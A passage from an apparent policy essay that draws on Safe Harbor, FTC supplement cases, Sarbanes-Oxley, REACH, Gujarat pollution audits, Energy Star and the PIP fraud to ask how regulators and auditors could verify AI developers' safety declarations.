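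Comparing records would not help with claims about internal monitoring, because there may be no second record. It would also fail if the third party distorted its figures to please a large customer. Still, the Danish results suggest that a regulator should look for independent records before seeking larger fines.

### Safe Harbor, where lying cost almost nothing

The US-EU Safe Harbor scheme shows what can happen when false declarations are easy to detect but carry no real penalty. From 2000, it allowed American companies to receive personal data from the EU if they certified to the US Department of Commerce each year that they followed a set of privacy principles. The department published a list of members, so anyone could check a company's claim to belong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was supposed to act against false claims, a role its staff called an "enforcement backstop" in *Privacy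 Enforcement and Safe Harbor* (2013).

Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, compared the list with companies' websites. The list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 were current members. A further 206 organisations claimed on their websites to be members when they were not. More than half of these claims had been false for over a year, and the oldest dated from June 2003. Connolly found no sign that the authorities had acted against any of these organisations.

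Most of the genuine members did not comply fully either. Only 348 passed when Connolly tested them against just one of the scheme's seven principles, on enforcement and dispute resolution, and a few basic requirements such as having a public privacy policy.

In October 2009 the FTC announced settlements with six companies. The Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Takes Additional Safe Harbor Related Enforcement Actions* (2009) called this a considerable increase in enforcement, but six is about 3% of the number of false claims Connolly had found. The companies paid nothing and promised not to misrepresent their membership of any privacy or security programme again.

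In *EU/US Safe Harbor*, Connolly (2013) told a European Parliament committee that the number of false claims had grown from 331 in 2010 to 427 by September 2013. Some of the companies making them were household names with hundreds of millions of customers. He had given his lists to the authorities, with little apparent effect.

The increase partly reflects the scheme's growth. In 2013, one in seven claims of membership was false. Adding the 206 false claims in 2008 to the 1,109 current members gives a rate of roughly one in six for that year, although some members did not mention the scheme on their websites. False claims were probably about as common in 2013 as before, a poor result after five years of publicity and six settlements.

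In the deterrence condition, d was close to 100%, because a checker only had to look up a name on a list. But q was very small and F was zero, so deterrence depended on R. Executives interviewed by the Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a think tank that defended the scheme, said the threats of FTC action and reputational damage were significant reasons to comply. That may well have been true of their companies, since most claims of membership were genuine. But the risk to reputation does little to deter a company that expects nobody to notice its false claim.

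Not all of the false claims were deliberate. According to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*, all six companies in the 2009 settlements had once been certified, but had let their certification lapse and left the old claim in their privacy policies. Many of the others had probably just forgotten to renew.

A small but almost certain fine would have suited such cases better than a large but unlikely one. If renewal would have cost a company $5,000 in fees and staff time, and the FTC acted on 3% of false claims, the fine would have had to be about $167,000 to make renewal worthwhile. If the FTC had compared every company's website with the list, which could have been mostly automated, and acted on every mismatch, a $5,000 fine would have been enough.

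The FTC did become more active, announcing settlements with twelve more companies in January 2014, including the Atlanta Falcons football team, and with another 13 in August 2015. Of those 13, seven had let their certification lapse and six had never held one, according to Out-Law's *US regulator warns against false 'safe harbour' claims*. The agency had also begun reviewing companies' websites at random and asking for documents to support their declarations, according to Robinson+Cole's *FTC settles false safe harbor allegations with thirteen companies*. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the scheme, mainly because of American surveillance, so there was little time to see whether random checks worked.

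The penalties remained light. According to the National Law Review, the order against Fantage.com banned the company for 20 years from misrepresenting its compliance and required it to keep detailed records. A company that breaks an order of this type can face fines, so the FTC had something like Harrington's strict group. But a company's first false claim still brought no fine, and few companies ever faced the risk of a fine for a second.

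The FTC did not accuse Fantage.com of breaking the privacy principles themselves. In 2009 it had also taken no action when Directors Desk, one of the six companies, failed to tell customers who would handle their complaints, though Connolly considered this an obvious breach. The agency mostly checked whether companies were on the list, and much less often whether they protected anyone's data. An AI regulator could easily do the same, confirming that developers publish their system cards on time but rarely checking whether the cards are true.

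## Who should have to prove that a declaration is true?

A regulator's chance of winning a case over a false declaration depends on what it has to prove. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and persuade the court, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing. Suppose a regulator checks one declaration in ten and a lie would earn a developer $50 million. If the regulator has to prove that the declaration is false, and succeeds one time in ten, the fine must be $5 billion to deter the lie. If it only has to prove that the developer lacked good evidence for the declaration, and succeeds nine times in ten, a fine of about $556 million is enough.

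US law applies both of these burdens to supplements, because the FDA oversees their labels and the FTC oversees their advertising. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted that the FDA must prove a claim on a label is false or misleading, and has no right to see the company's evidence. If the company makes the same claim in an advertisement, the FTC can bring a case on the grounds that the company had no reasonable basis for it, without having to show that the supplement doesn't work.

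The FDA and the FTC both describe good evidence as "competent and reliable scientific evidence". When a company has no such evidence on file, the FDA's case against it is harder to win, but the FTC may be able to win on that fact alone.

The FTC reasons in a policy statement that an objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none. An advertiser without a reasonable basis has therefore misled buyers about its evidence, even if the product works. An advertiser that claims a specific level of support, for example by saying "tests prove", must have at least that level.

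### Pfizer and the pomegranate

The FTC announced the reasonable-basis rule on 18 July 1972, in a case about a Pfizer product for minor burns and sunburn. Hobbs, a lawyer who helped draft the decision, recalls that it relied on the Commission's little-used power over unfair practices and set a sliding scale for how much evidence a claim needs. The FTC still uses that scale, considering the type of product, the type of claim, the benefit if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, how easily the company could obtain evidence, and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable.

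A company can also break the rule by using its evidence selectively, even if it has plenty. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice and supplements, and its owners had spent more than $35 million on medical research by 2010. Judge Srinivasan (2015), in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, describes how the company used the results. In one small study of ten patients who drank the juice for a year, the thickness of an artery wall fell by up to 30%, a sign of less plaque. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, compared the juice with a placebo and found no significant difference. POM delayed publication of the largest trial. In 2008 and 2009, after both trials had finished, it spent $1 million on a campaign that advertised the 30% figure and mentioned neither trial.

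POM treated a study of erectile dysfunction the same way. On a single question that nobody had validated, the juice fell just short of a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.058). On the validated 15-question test, the result was far from significant (p = 0.72). The company's press release named both measures but gave results only for the first.

The FTC found that 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items were false or misleading, and the appeals court upheld its decision that the company had broken the law. The court accepted that a company needs at least one randomised, controlled human trial before it claims that a product treats or prevents a disease. POM objected that such trials cost too much, but Srinivasan answered that a company with weaker evidence can make a weaker claim and disclose the limits of its research.

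### Why courts prefer disclaimers to bans

The First Amendment protects advertising, though less strongly than political speech. The government may ban misleading advertising. For other advertising, it has to show that a restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. So a regulator that makes companies prove their claims may have to justify that requirement in court.

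*Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) is the main case on how this applies to supplements. The ruling, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, led the FDA to allow weakly supported health claims with disclaimers about the evidence. Under *Pearson* and later cases, the FDA must consider a disclaimer before it refuses a claim that has some credible evidence.

Although the FTC won its case against POM, the court applied the same principle to narrow the Commission's order. The order had required the company to have two randomised trials before making any disease claim in future. The court reduced this to one, because requiring two for every claim could keep useful, truthful information from consumers. Srinivasan gave the hypothetical example of a supplement whose benefit a single large, perfectly conducted trial had shown so clearly that every expert accepted it.

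However, a disclaimer has to make clear that the evidence is weak. POM had called some of its results "promising" or "preliminary", which the FTC thought made the results sound favorable. The FTC suggested that it might have been enough to say the evidence was inconclusive.

*Pearson* suggests that an American regulator could more easily require an AI developer to add "our tests cannot settle this" to a safety claim than ban the claim. Courts might not treat a system card as advertising, though, since much of it resembles research, which has stronger free-speech protection. Disclaimers also do less good in AI. A shopper who reads that the evidence for a supplement is inconclusive can choose not to buy it, but most of the people a dangerous model could harm will never read its system card.

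### Prevagen, ten years on

The litigation over Prevagen, a supplement sold to improve memory, shows how slowly the reasonable-basis rule can work. The FTC and New York's attorney general sued its maker, Quincy Bioscience, in January 2017. A judge dismissed the case that September. According to CSPI, he held that the agencies had shown only that the way Quincy re-analysed its data after the study made the memory claims more likely to be wrong, not that they were wrong. In effect, he required the FTC to meet the burden of proof that the FDA bears. An appeals court revived the case in 2019.

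In March 2024, the jury found that reliable scientific evidence supported none of Quincy's eight statements about Prevagen, according to *Cognitive Dissonance* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Mintz. But the jury found only two of the statements "materially misleading", both about memory problems associated with ageing. A lack of evidence is therefore not always enough to make a claim unlawful, because under the FTC's rule too, the claim must matter to buyers.

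The judge nevertheless ordered Quincy to stop making all eight statements, and the court's *Order* of December 2024 confirmed the ban, which applies nationwide. Quincy has paid no penalty in this case. The FTC lost its claim for money after a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, according to *Prevagen*, a timeline by the consumer group TINA.org. The judge refused New York's request for penalties, partly because the evidence showed that Quincy had intended no harm.

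Both sides appealed. Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026) reports that at the hearing on 26 February 2026, Quincy called the ban on the other six statements "punishment without liability". The judges asked how a jury could have acquitted the company over statements that it had found unsupported. Two were also concerned that the lower court had barely explained why it refused to consider penalties. No ruling appears to have followed.

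Nearly eight years passed between the complaint and the order to stop. A reasonable-basis rule makes a case easier to win, but a company can keep making its claims while the case goes on.

### Does every health claim need a trial?

In 2022 guidance, the FTC said that companies will "as a general matter" need randomised, controlled human trials to support claims about health benefits. The Council for Responsible Nutrition's *Petition to Clarify Certain Aspects of Health Products Compliance Guidance* objects that no law requires this. The trade association argues that such a standard would be stricter than the rules for new drugs, since the FDA accepts some drug studies without randomisation or a placebo.

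The petition's best example is vitamin B12. Scientists learned what it does from an uncontrolled 1926 study of 45 anaemic patients who ate liver, and from later laboratory work. A trial today would have to give some people a placebo instead of a nutrient they need, which would be unethical. The petition also repeats the industry's point about the cost of trials on unpatented products. The council fears that companies will stop making true statements about nutrients because they can't afford the evidence the FTC wants.

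That argument is good for B12 but weak for a supplement like Prevagen, whose benefits nobody has established by other means. The council also makes the guidance sound more rigid than it is. The phrase "as a general matter" allows exceptions, and the petition itself notes that the FTC cited a more flexible standard for general health claims in April 2023. Courts have not always accepted the agency's demands for trials. Bayer won a case over its claim that a probiotic helped to defend against occasional constipation and bloating, although the FTC's expert had insisted on a randomised trial of the full product.

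These disputes are about how much evidence is reasonable. A legislature could require companies to produce whatever evidence they have without first settling that question.

### Five ways to shift the burden

The table sets out five duties that a law could impose, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Duty | Honest firm with good evidence | Liar | Firm that doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the evidence | Pays a little for storage | Keeps a poor file, or none, and hopes nobody asks | Can carry on without finding out |
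| Produce it on demand | Spends some time and risks a leak | Has to forge evidence, or refuse and pay the penalty for refusing | Has to reveal how little it has, if anyone asks |
| Treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing | Is safe unless it has lost its records | Gains nothing by refusing or by destroying the file | Has to test the product or withdraw the claim |
| Make an officer certify the claim personally | Pays for internal checks | Needs an officer who will risk prosecution or can be kept in the dark | Has an officer with a reason to ask questions, or to avoid the answers |
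| Prove the claim before sale | Loses time and money although the claim is true | Has to forge evidence before earning anything | Can't sell until it finds out |

The law on supplement labels only requires companies to keep the evidence for their claims. A duty to produce that evidence works only if the penalty for refusing is high. Suppose a company faces a $1 million fine for a false claim but only $100,000 for withholding its file. A company that lied will withhold the file. If the law treats the claim as false whenever the evidence is missing, that company faces the full $1 million either way. The FTC's rule has much the same effect, because making a claim without a reasonable basis is itself a violation.

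That presumption hurts a firm that made a true claim but lost its records. A legislature could reduce this harm by letting the firm repeat the test and by limiting how long firms must keep records.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify in each annual and quarterly report that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act was wilful.

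Supplement makers also have someone sign their notices to the FDA, but a finance chief who could go to prison has a stronger reason to ask subordinates for proof and make them sign for their own figures. The threat of prison helps most with firms that don't know whether their claims are true.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, executives certify that, as far as they know, their company's financial reports are accurate. This wording is a weakness because an officer may escape punishment if prosecutors can't prove what he knew, so some officers may prefer not to be told. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was among the first chief executives to stand trial under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

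The FTC avoids that problem by seeking only an order to stop, which doesn't require it to prove knowledge. POM's former president, Matthew Tupper, argued that he had not known the advertisements were misleading and that one of the owners had the final say. The court held that neither point mattered, because the FTC wanted only such an order and Tupper had edited the advertisements and had authority over which ones ran. A legislature could combine the two approaches, with prison for officers who lie and a temporary ban on signing declarations for those who failed to ask whether they were true.

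The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, puts the burden of proof on the seller under the principle of "no data, no market." A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its hazards. Without a registration, it can't legally sell the substance. Larger quantities require more data.

The agency first checks only that a file is complete, not that its studies are good, so registration doesn't amount to approval. It later examines some of the files in depth, and has found important gaps in many of them. The requirement therefore keeps firms with no file off the market, but a dishonest or careless firm can still get in with a poor one.

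REACH also addresses the supplement industry's complaint about unpatented products. Companies that register the same substance must share data from animal tests and split the cost, so no firm has to pay for evidence that its rivals use for free.

### "The model does not reach our high-risk threshold"

Suppose three AI developers each publish this sentence with a new model, and each has set its threshold at 80% on a test of the model's ability to help with biological weapons. The developers and figures are invented.

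- Developer A ran the test five times on the final model. The scores were between 55% and 60%, and it kept the records.
- Developer B also ran the test five times. Four scores were below 75%, but a run with better prompts reached 84%. It reported only the four.
- Developer C tested an earlier version and then asked a dozen employees whether the final model seemed more dangerous. Most said no.

Under SB 53, the attorney general would first have to prove that the sentence was materially false or misleading. Developer A is safe. Developer B would be in serious trouble if the state learned of the fifth run, because nobody could say it made its statement in good faith. But the state would probably need a whistleblower or a subpoena to find out. Developer C is fairly safe because nobody has measured the final model, so the state can't easily prove that the model reaches the threshold.

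SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith matters only after the state has proved its case. The text in AGORA doesn't say who has to prove that the exception applies. Courts often put that burden on whoever relies on an exception, so Developer C might have to show that trusting a dozen colleagues was reasonable. But the state may never prove its case, partly because SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep their test records. Its five-year rule covers only the unredacted versions of documents they publish.

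Under a reasonable-basis rule, Developer A can settle the matter by handing over its records. Developer B can't rely on its four good results, just as POM couldn't rely on its small study after two larger ones had failed to support it. B could still delete the fifth run, so the rule works best with a record of tests that the developer can't alter. Developer C's position changes most. Its sentence implies a measurement that C never made, so the regulator doesn't have to test the model, and C may lose even though its model is well below the threshold.

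The burden of proof would matter for real disclosures. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the release. If the state had to prove Anthropic's conclusion false, it would have no case. Under a reasonable-basis rule, a company must have adequate evidence when it makes a claim, so the later evidence wouldn't help. Anthropic might still have won, since a regulator could have judged the evidence it had at the time adequate.

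The FTC's factors don't settle how much evidence a declaration should need. A false declaration could contribute to many deaths, which supports a high standard, but the evidence is hard to obtain, which supports a lower one. In the POM case, the FTC could call heart and cancer specialists who agreed that randomised trials were needed, but AI evaluators have no test that is as widely accepted.

California might not need a new law to try this. The attorney general could argue that Developer C's sentence was "misleading" under SB 53 because it implied that C had evidence it didn't have. No court appears to have considered this argument. The FTC reasons the same way about advertising, and its rule isn't limited to health products, so the rule might also apply if a developer used the sentence to sell a model.

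### What could go wrong

Cost is the weakest objection to requiring proof from the companies that SB 53 can fine. They already run most of the tests, so keeping the results and handing them over would add little expense. Providing evidence for every sentence in a 200-page system card would be expensive, but a legislature could limit the duty to claims that the release decision depends on, and require less of smaller developers.

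Trade secrets are a more serious problem, because the evidence behind a threshold claim could help rivals or attackers. The developer could give it to a regulator in confidence, as the EU already requires when the AI Office asks for documentation. The public would then have to trust the regulator's judgement, and a leak of biological test results could be dangerous. Inspectors could read the most sensitive evidence on the developer's premises and take no copies.

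Stronger burdens of proof also encourage vague wording. After the court banned Quincy's eight statements, the company advertised Prevagen with the tagline "For Your Brain". New York asked the judge to stop that too, but in January 2026 he refused because the slogan was not part of the original case. An AI developer could similarly replace "does not reach our threshold" with "in our judgement, risks remain manageable". The FTC's rule covers objective claims, so it might not cover the second statement.

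A law can prevent this by requiring the developer to state whether its model reaches each threshold in its framework, with "yes", "no" and "we can't tell" as the only permitted answers. That wouldn't help if the threshold were vague.

The hardest objection is that no current test can prove some claims, such as OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. If the law treated every unproven safety claim as false, or required proof before release, no developer could release such a model. Some people would welcome that result, but a legislature that wants a ban should vote for one rather than create it through a rule about evidence.

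"We can't tell" is a better answer than an unsupported "no", provided it has consequences. A law could require a developer that gives this answer to apply the same safeguards as if the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Some models would have safeguards they didn't need, which would block some harmless requests. But a developer that found the safeguards too expensive would have a reason to build a better test.

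## Does an independent auditor solve the problem?

Even when a developer has to produce its evidence, somebody qualified has to examine it. The developer could be required to hire an independent auditor, but developers usually choose and pay their auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

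### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The system was strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. In the year before the experiment, the regulator also punished about a tenth of the plants studied by cutting off their electricity or water.

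Audit prices were too low for many auditors to have been taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly picked about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

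- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

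Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could check the auditors' reports there. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

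Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that rate by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the comparison plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own research centre, gives the reduction as 28%. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping their most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because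 the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits probably reduced pollution only because the regulator was ready to punish the violations they revealed.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say for certain which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, and only at plants under the new system, which suggests that this pay mattered. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor who received a higher fee.

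In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice.

### A petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star, a US label for energy-efficient products, went to fake products when nobody confirmed that an outside check had taken place. In 2010 most manufacturers certified their own products. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers and sought the label for 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that officials certified 15 of them, rejected two and never responded on the other three.

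One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials said its efficiency figures were plausible, so probably nobody had read the description. They approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. They also approved an air cleaner that was shown on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster attached. Real companies then tried to place orders with two of the fake firms.

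Only four of the 20 products needed third-party verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after asking the designated testing body, which had never heard of it, and rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from an approved laboratory. But for the air cleaner, the investigators left the laboratory's file number blank, and officials accepted their word by email that the product met the safety standard. The fourth product, a string of lights, was among those that got no answer.

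The investigators tested only how easy it was to get the label, so their results don't show how many real products carried it wrongly. Officials replied that they also tested some products already on sale, but they still tightened the rules. According to the US Department of Energy (DOE, 2013), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began in 2011 to require certification by an outside body before a product could carry the label. Manufacturers can still use their own laboratories if the test is witnessed or supervised, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*.

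The outside bodies also retest products after they go on sale, and for many product types they must retest at least 10% of models each year. EPA's *2024 ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* (2023) explains that the agency may nominate up to half of these and the certifier picks the rest at random. In 2023 they tested 1,218 models, and EPA disqualified 74, including 45 lighting products. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports this as a compliance rate of 94%. ENERGY STAR now keeps a closer watch on companies linked to bulb makers with high failure rates.

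The 94% may not hold for the whole market, because EPA chooses some of the models that are tested. We also can't tell how much the reform helped without a comparable figure from before 2011. But a manufacturer that exaggerates now runs a real risk that someone will take its product off a shelf and test it.

### The certifier that PIP deceived

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had an outside certifier for years and deceived it. Under European law, PIP needed a certificate from a "notified body", a private organisation authorised by a national government to assess medical devices. Manufacturers could choose any notified body in the EU, according to *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), a report by the French health ministry and Afssaps, the French medical products regulator. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing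 company, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed that approval three times.

PIP had declared that it filled its implants with a gel from the supplier Nusil, but criminal investigators later established that it had been using a different gel since October 2002. Richards reports in *Breast Implants Arrest Made* that the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to making silicone in-house and telling employees to hide it from inspectors. After an unusual number of implants had ruptured, the French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and discovered the fraud, which had lasted more than seven years.

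TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's documents and procedures. A French commercial court noted that the auditor announced its visits in advance and never took an implant from the production line for analysis. Yet the documents alone should have raised suspicion. According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. The auditors checked PIP's purchasing department in November of that year.

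TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the company as a victim of a "particularly sophisticated fraud", and the criminal courts did convict PIP's managers of defrauding it. The company says its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the implants. It also argued in court that comparing gel purchases with production would have been complicated, because PIP bought many materials for many products and held stocks from earlier years.

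The EU's highest court partly agreed in 2017. It held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must act if it sees signs that a product may break the rules. France's Cour de cassation decided that the missing gel purchases were an obvious sign and justified a surprise visit.

Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* presented that 2023 ruling as final confirmation of the certifier's liability, while TÜV Rheinland stressed that the court had overturned all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the case back to an appeal court in Lyon. One reason it overturned them was that the appeal judges had held the certifier responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that in 2024 the Cour de cassation again held that the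 certifier could be liable.

Regardless of what TÜV Rheinland owed the patients, its audits had a basic weakness because PIP wrote the documents and so decided what the auditors would read. PIP could not have controlled the result of a chemical analysis of an implant bought from a clinic. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation* links the scandal to stricter EU rules and gives May 2021 as the date they became mandatory.

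The PIP audits also stayed largely private. The certifier sent its reports to the manufacturer, and Afssaps notes that the law didn't require the certifier to pass the assessment files to the authorities automatically. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator received every audit report that plants submitted.

### The auditors AI developers will have

An auditor's reliability depends less on being a separate company than on who chooses and pays it, what it can see and publish, whether anyone checks its work, and whether it tests the product or only the paperwork. Gujarat's auditors were separate companies but were still dishonest, and TÜV Rheinland was a separate company but still failed to detect a fraud. AI developers' new arrangements for outside scrutiny do well on some of these points and badly on others.

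Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) sets out the terms of the act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. Two developers have also let evaluators in voluntarily. Anthropic announced its terms with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

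| | Illinois audits | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer | An independent third party that the developer retains | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| When | Every year from 2028 | Announced in October 2026 | Announced in November 2026 |
| What they examine | Compliance with the act, and the internal controls meant to ensure it | Anthropic's work, with access like an employee's | Whatever falls within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
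| Who publishes | The developer, which may redact the report | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | The assessors; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| If the developer refuses | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |

Other states have been less willing to require audits. New York's lawmakers removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, and California's removed one from SB 53.

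### Who chooses and who pays

The developer chooses its examiner in all three arrangements. An Illinois auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which should rule out the worst candidates. But Levi and colleagues describe no rule that would stop a developer that gets a harsh report in 2028 from hiring a different auditor in 2029.

For evaluators such as METR, access may matter more than money. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator that loses access to one has little else to study. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent the government and a bank can't remove them. Dependence on access has not stopped METR from sharply criticising Anthropic's risk reports, though a newer organisation with less of a reputation might be more cautious.

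Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors' independence by having them disclose their financial ties, setting standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They are less definite about payment, and say only that alternatives to having the developer pay should be "urgently explored".

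Illinois already has part of what it would need to adopt an alternative tested in Gujarat. The state is allowed to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act. It could also charge them for audits and pay the auditors itself, though legislators would probably have to change the law first.

Random assignment would be harder to copy, because Gujarat's experiment drew on dozens of audit firms and very few organisations can examine a frontier model. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a lottery might often select the auditor the developer would have chosen. The state could still choose the auditor, which would at least stop a developer from dismissing one it disliked.

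Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with different parts of this problem. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. The original version would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to choose the least demanding body, much as PIP could choose among Europe's certifiers. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help a regulator find bad auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and certification made little difference until somebody repeated their measurements.

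### The product or the paperwork

Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a developer has obeyed the act. The act requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so the auditor will compare what the developer does with what it promised. The auditor must explain every departure from the rules and recommend improvements, but the act doesn't set the framework's thresholds, so a developer with lenient ones could get an excellent report.

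This kind of audit would still have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework. An auditor could have examined the tests behind OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and asked staff when they had settled on their reading of the disputed clause. An audit would have been less useful for Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The statement was technically accurate, so an auditor looking for breaches might well have passed it.

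Annual audits are also too infrequent for the AI industry. At its recent pace, Anthropic could release four or five frontier models between audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. Under their proposal, new releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and software would continuously monitor models for changes in behavior.

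Outsiders can test a model directly, as Energy Star's certifiers test a refrigerator, but a model's aims are much harder to measure than a refrigerator's electricity use. An AI audit therefore has to include reading internal records, even though PIP shows how much a company can do to control what its auditors read.

### What the auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels, which readers can use to see how far an auditor had to trust the company. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and say the companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation instead of one model.

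METR's new access to Anthropic probably moves it towards that second level. At either level, a company as determined as PIP might still fool its auditors. The public therefore learns very little from a statement that "independent experts reviewed this model" unless it also gives the level.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would benefit from its recommendations, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which are three of OpenAI's four assessors. That is a reason to read its optimism about audits with some care, but the authors are also frank about what current audits can't do.

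Auditors learn a good deal by talking to staff. METR discovered a mistake in Anthropic's first sabotage report only because it asked a follow-up question. Employees who fear for their jobs may answer such questions less freely, and a dispute at OpenAI raises that concern. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

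Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers shared something they shouldn't have. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from an evaluator it has invited in. But if staff don't know what they're allowed to share, their safest course is to say as little as possible. Developers could reduce this problem by making a written agreement with evaluators about what employees may discuss, and telling employees before the work starts. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to the attorney general, but it doesn't obviously cover a conversation with a private evaluator.

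### What the auditor can publish, and who checks it

METR has more control over publishing its findings than an Illinois auditor will have. METR writes and publishes its own reports on Anthropic. In Illinois, the developer will publish a redacted copy of the audit report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it, and must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

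OpenAI's right to request delays could matter as much as its right to redact, because a warning about a model is most useful before or just after the model is released. Three months later, the developer may already have replaced the model.

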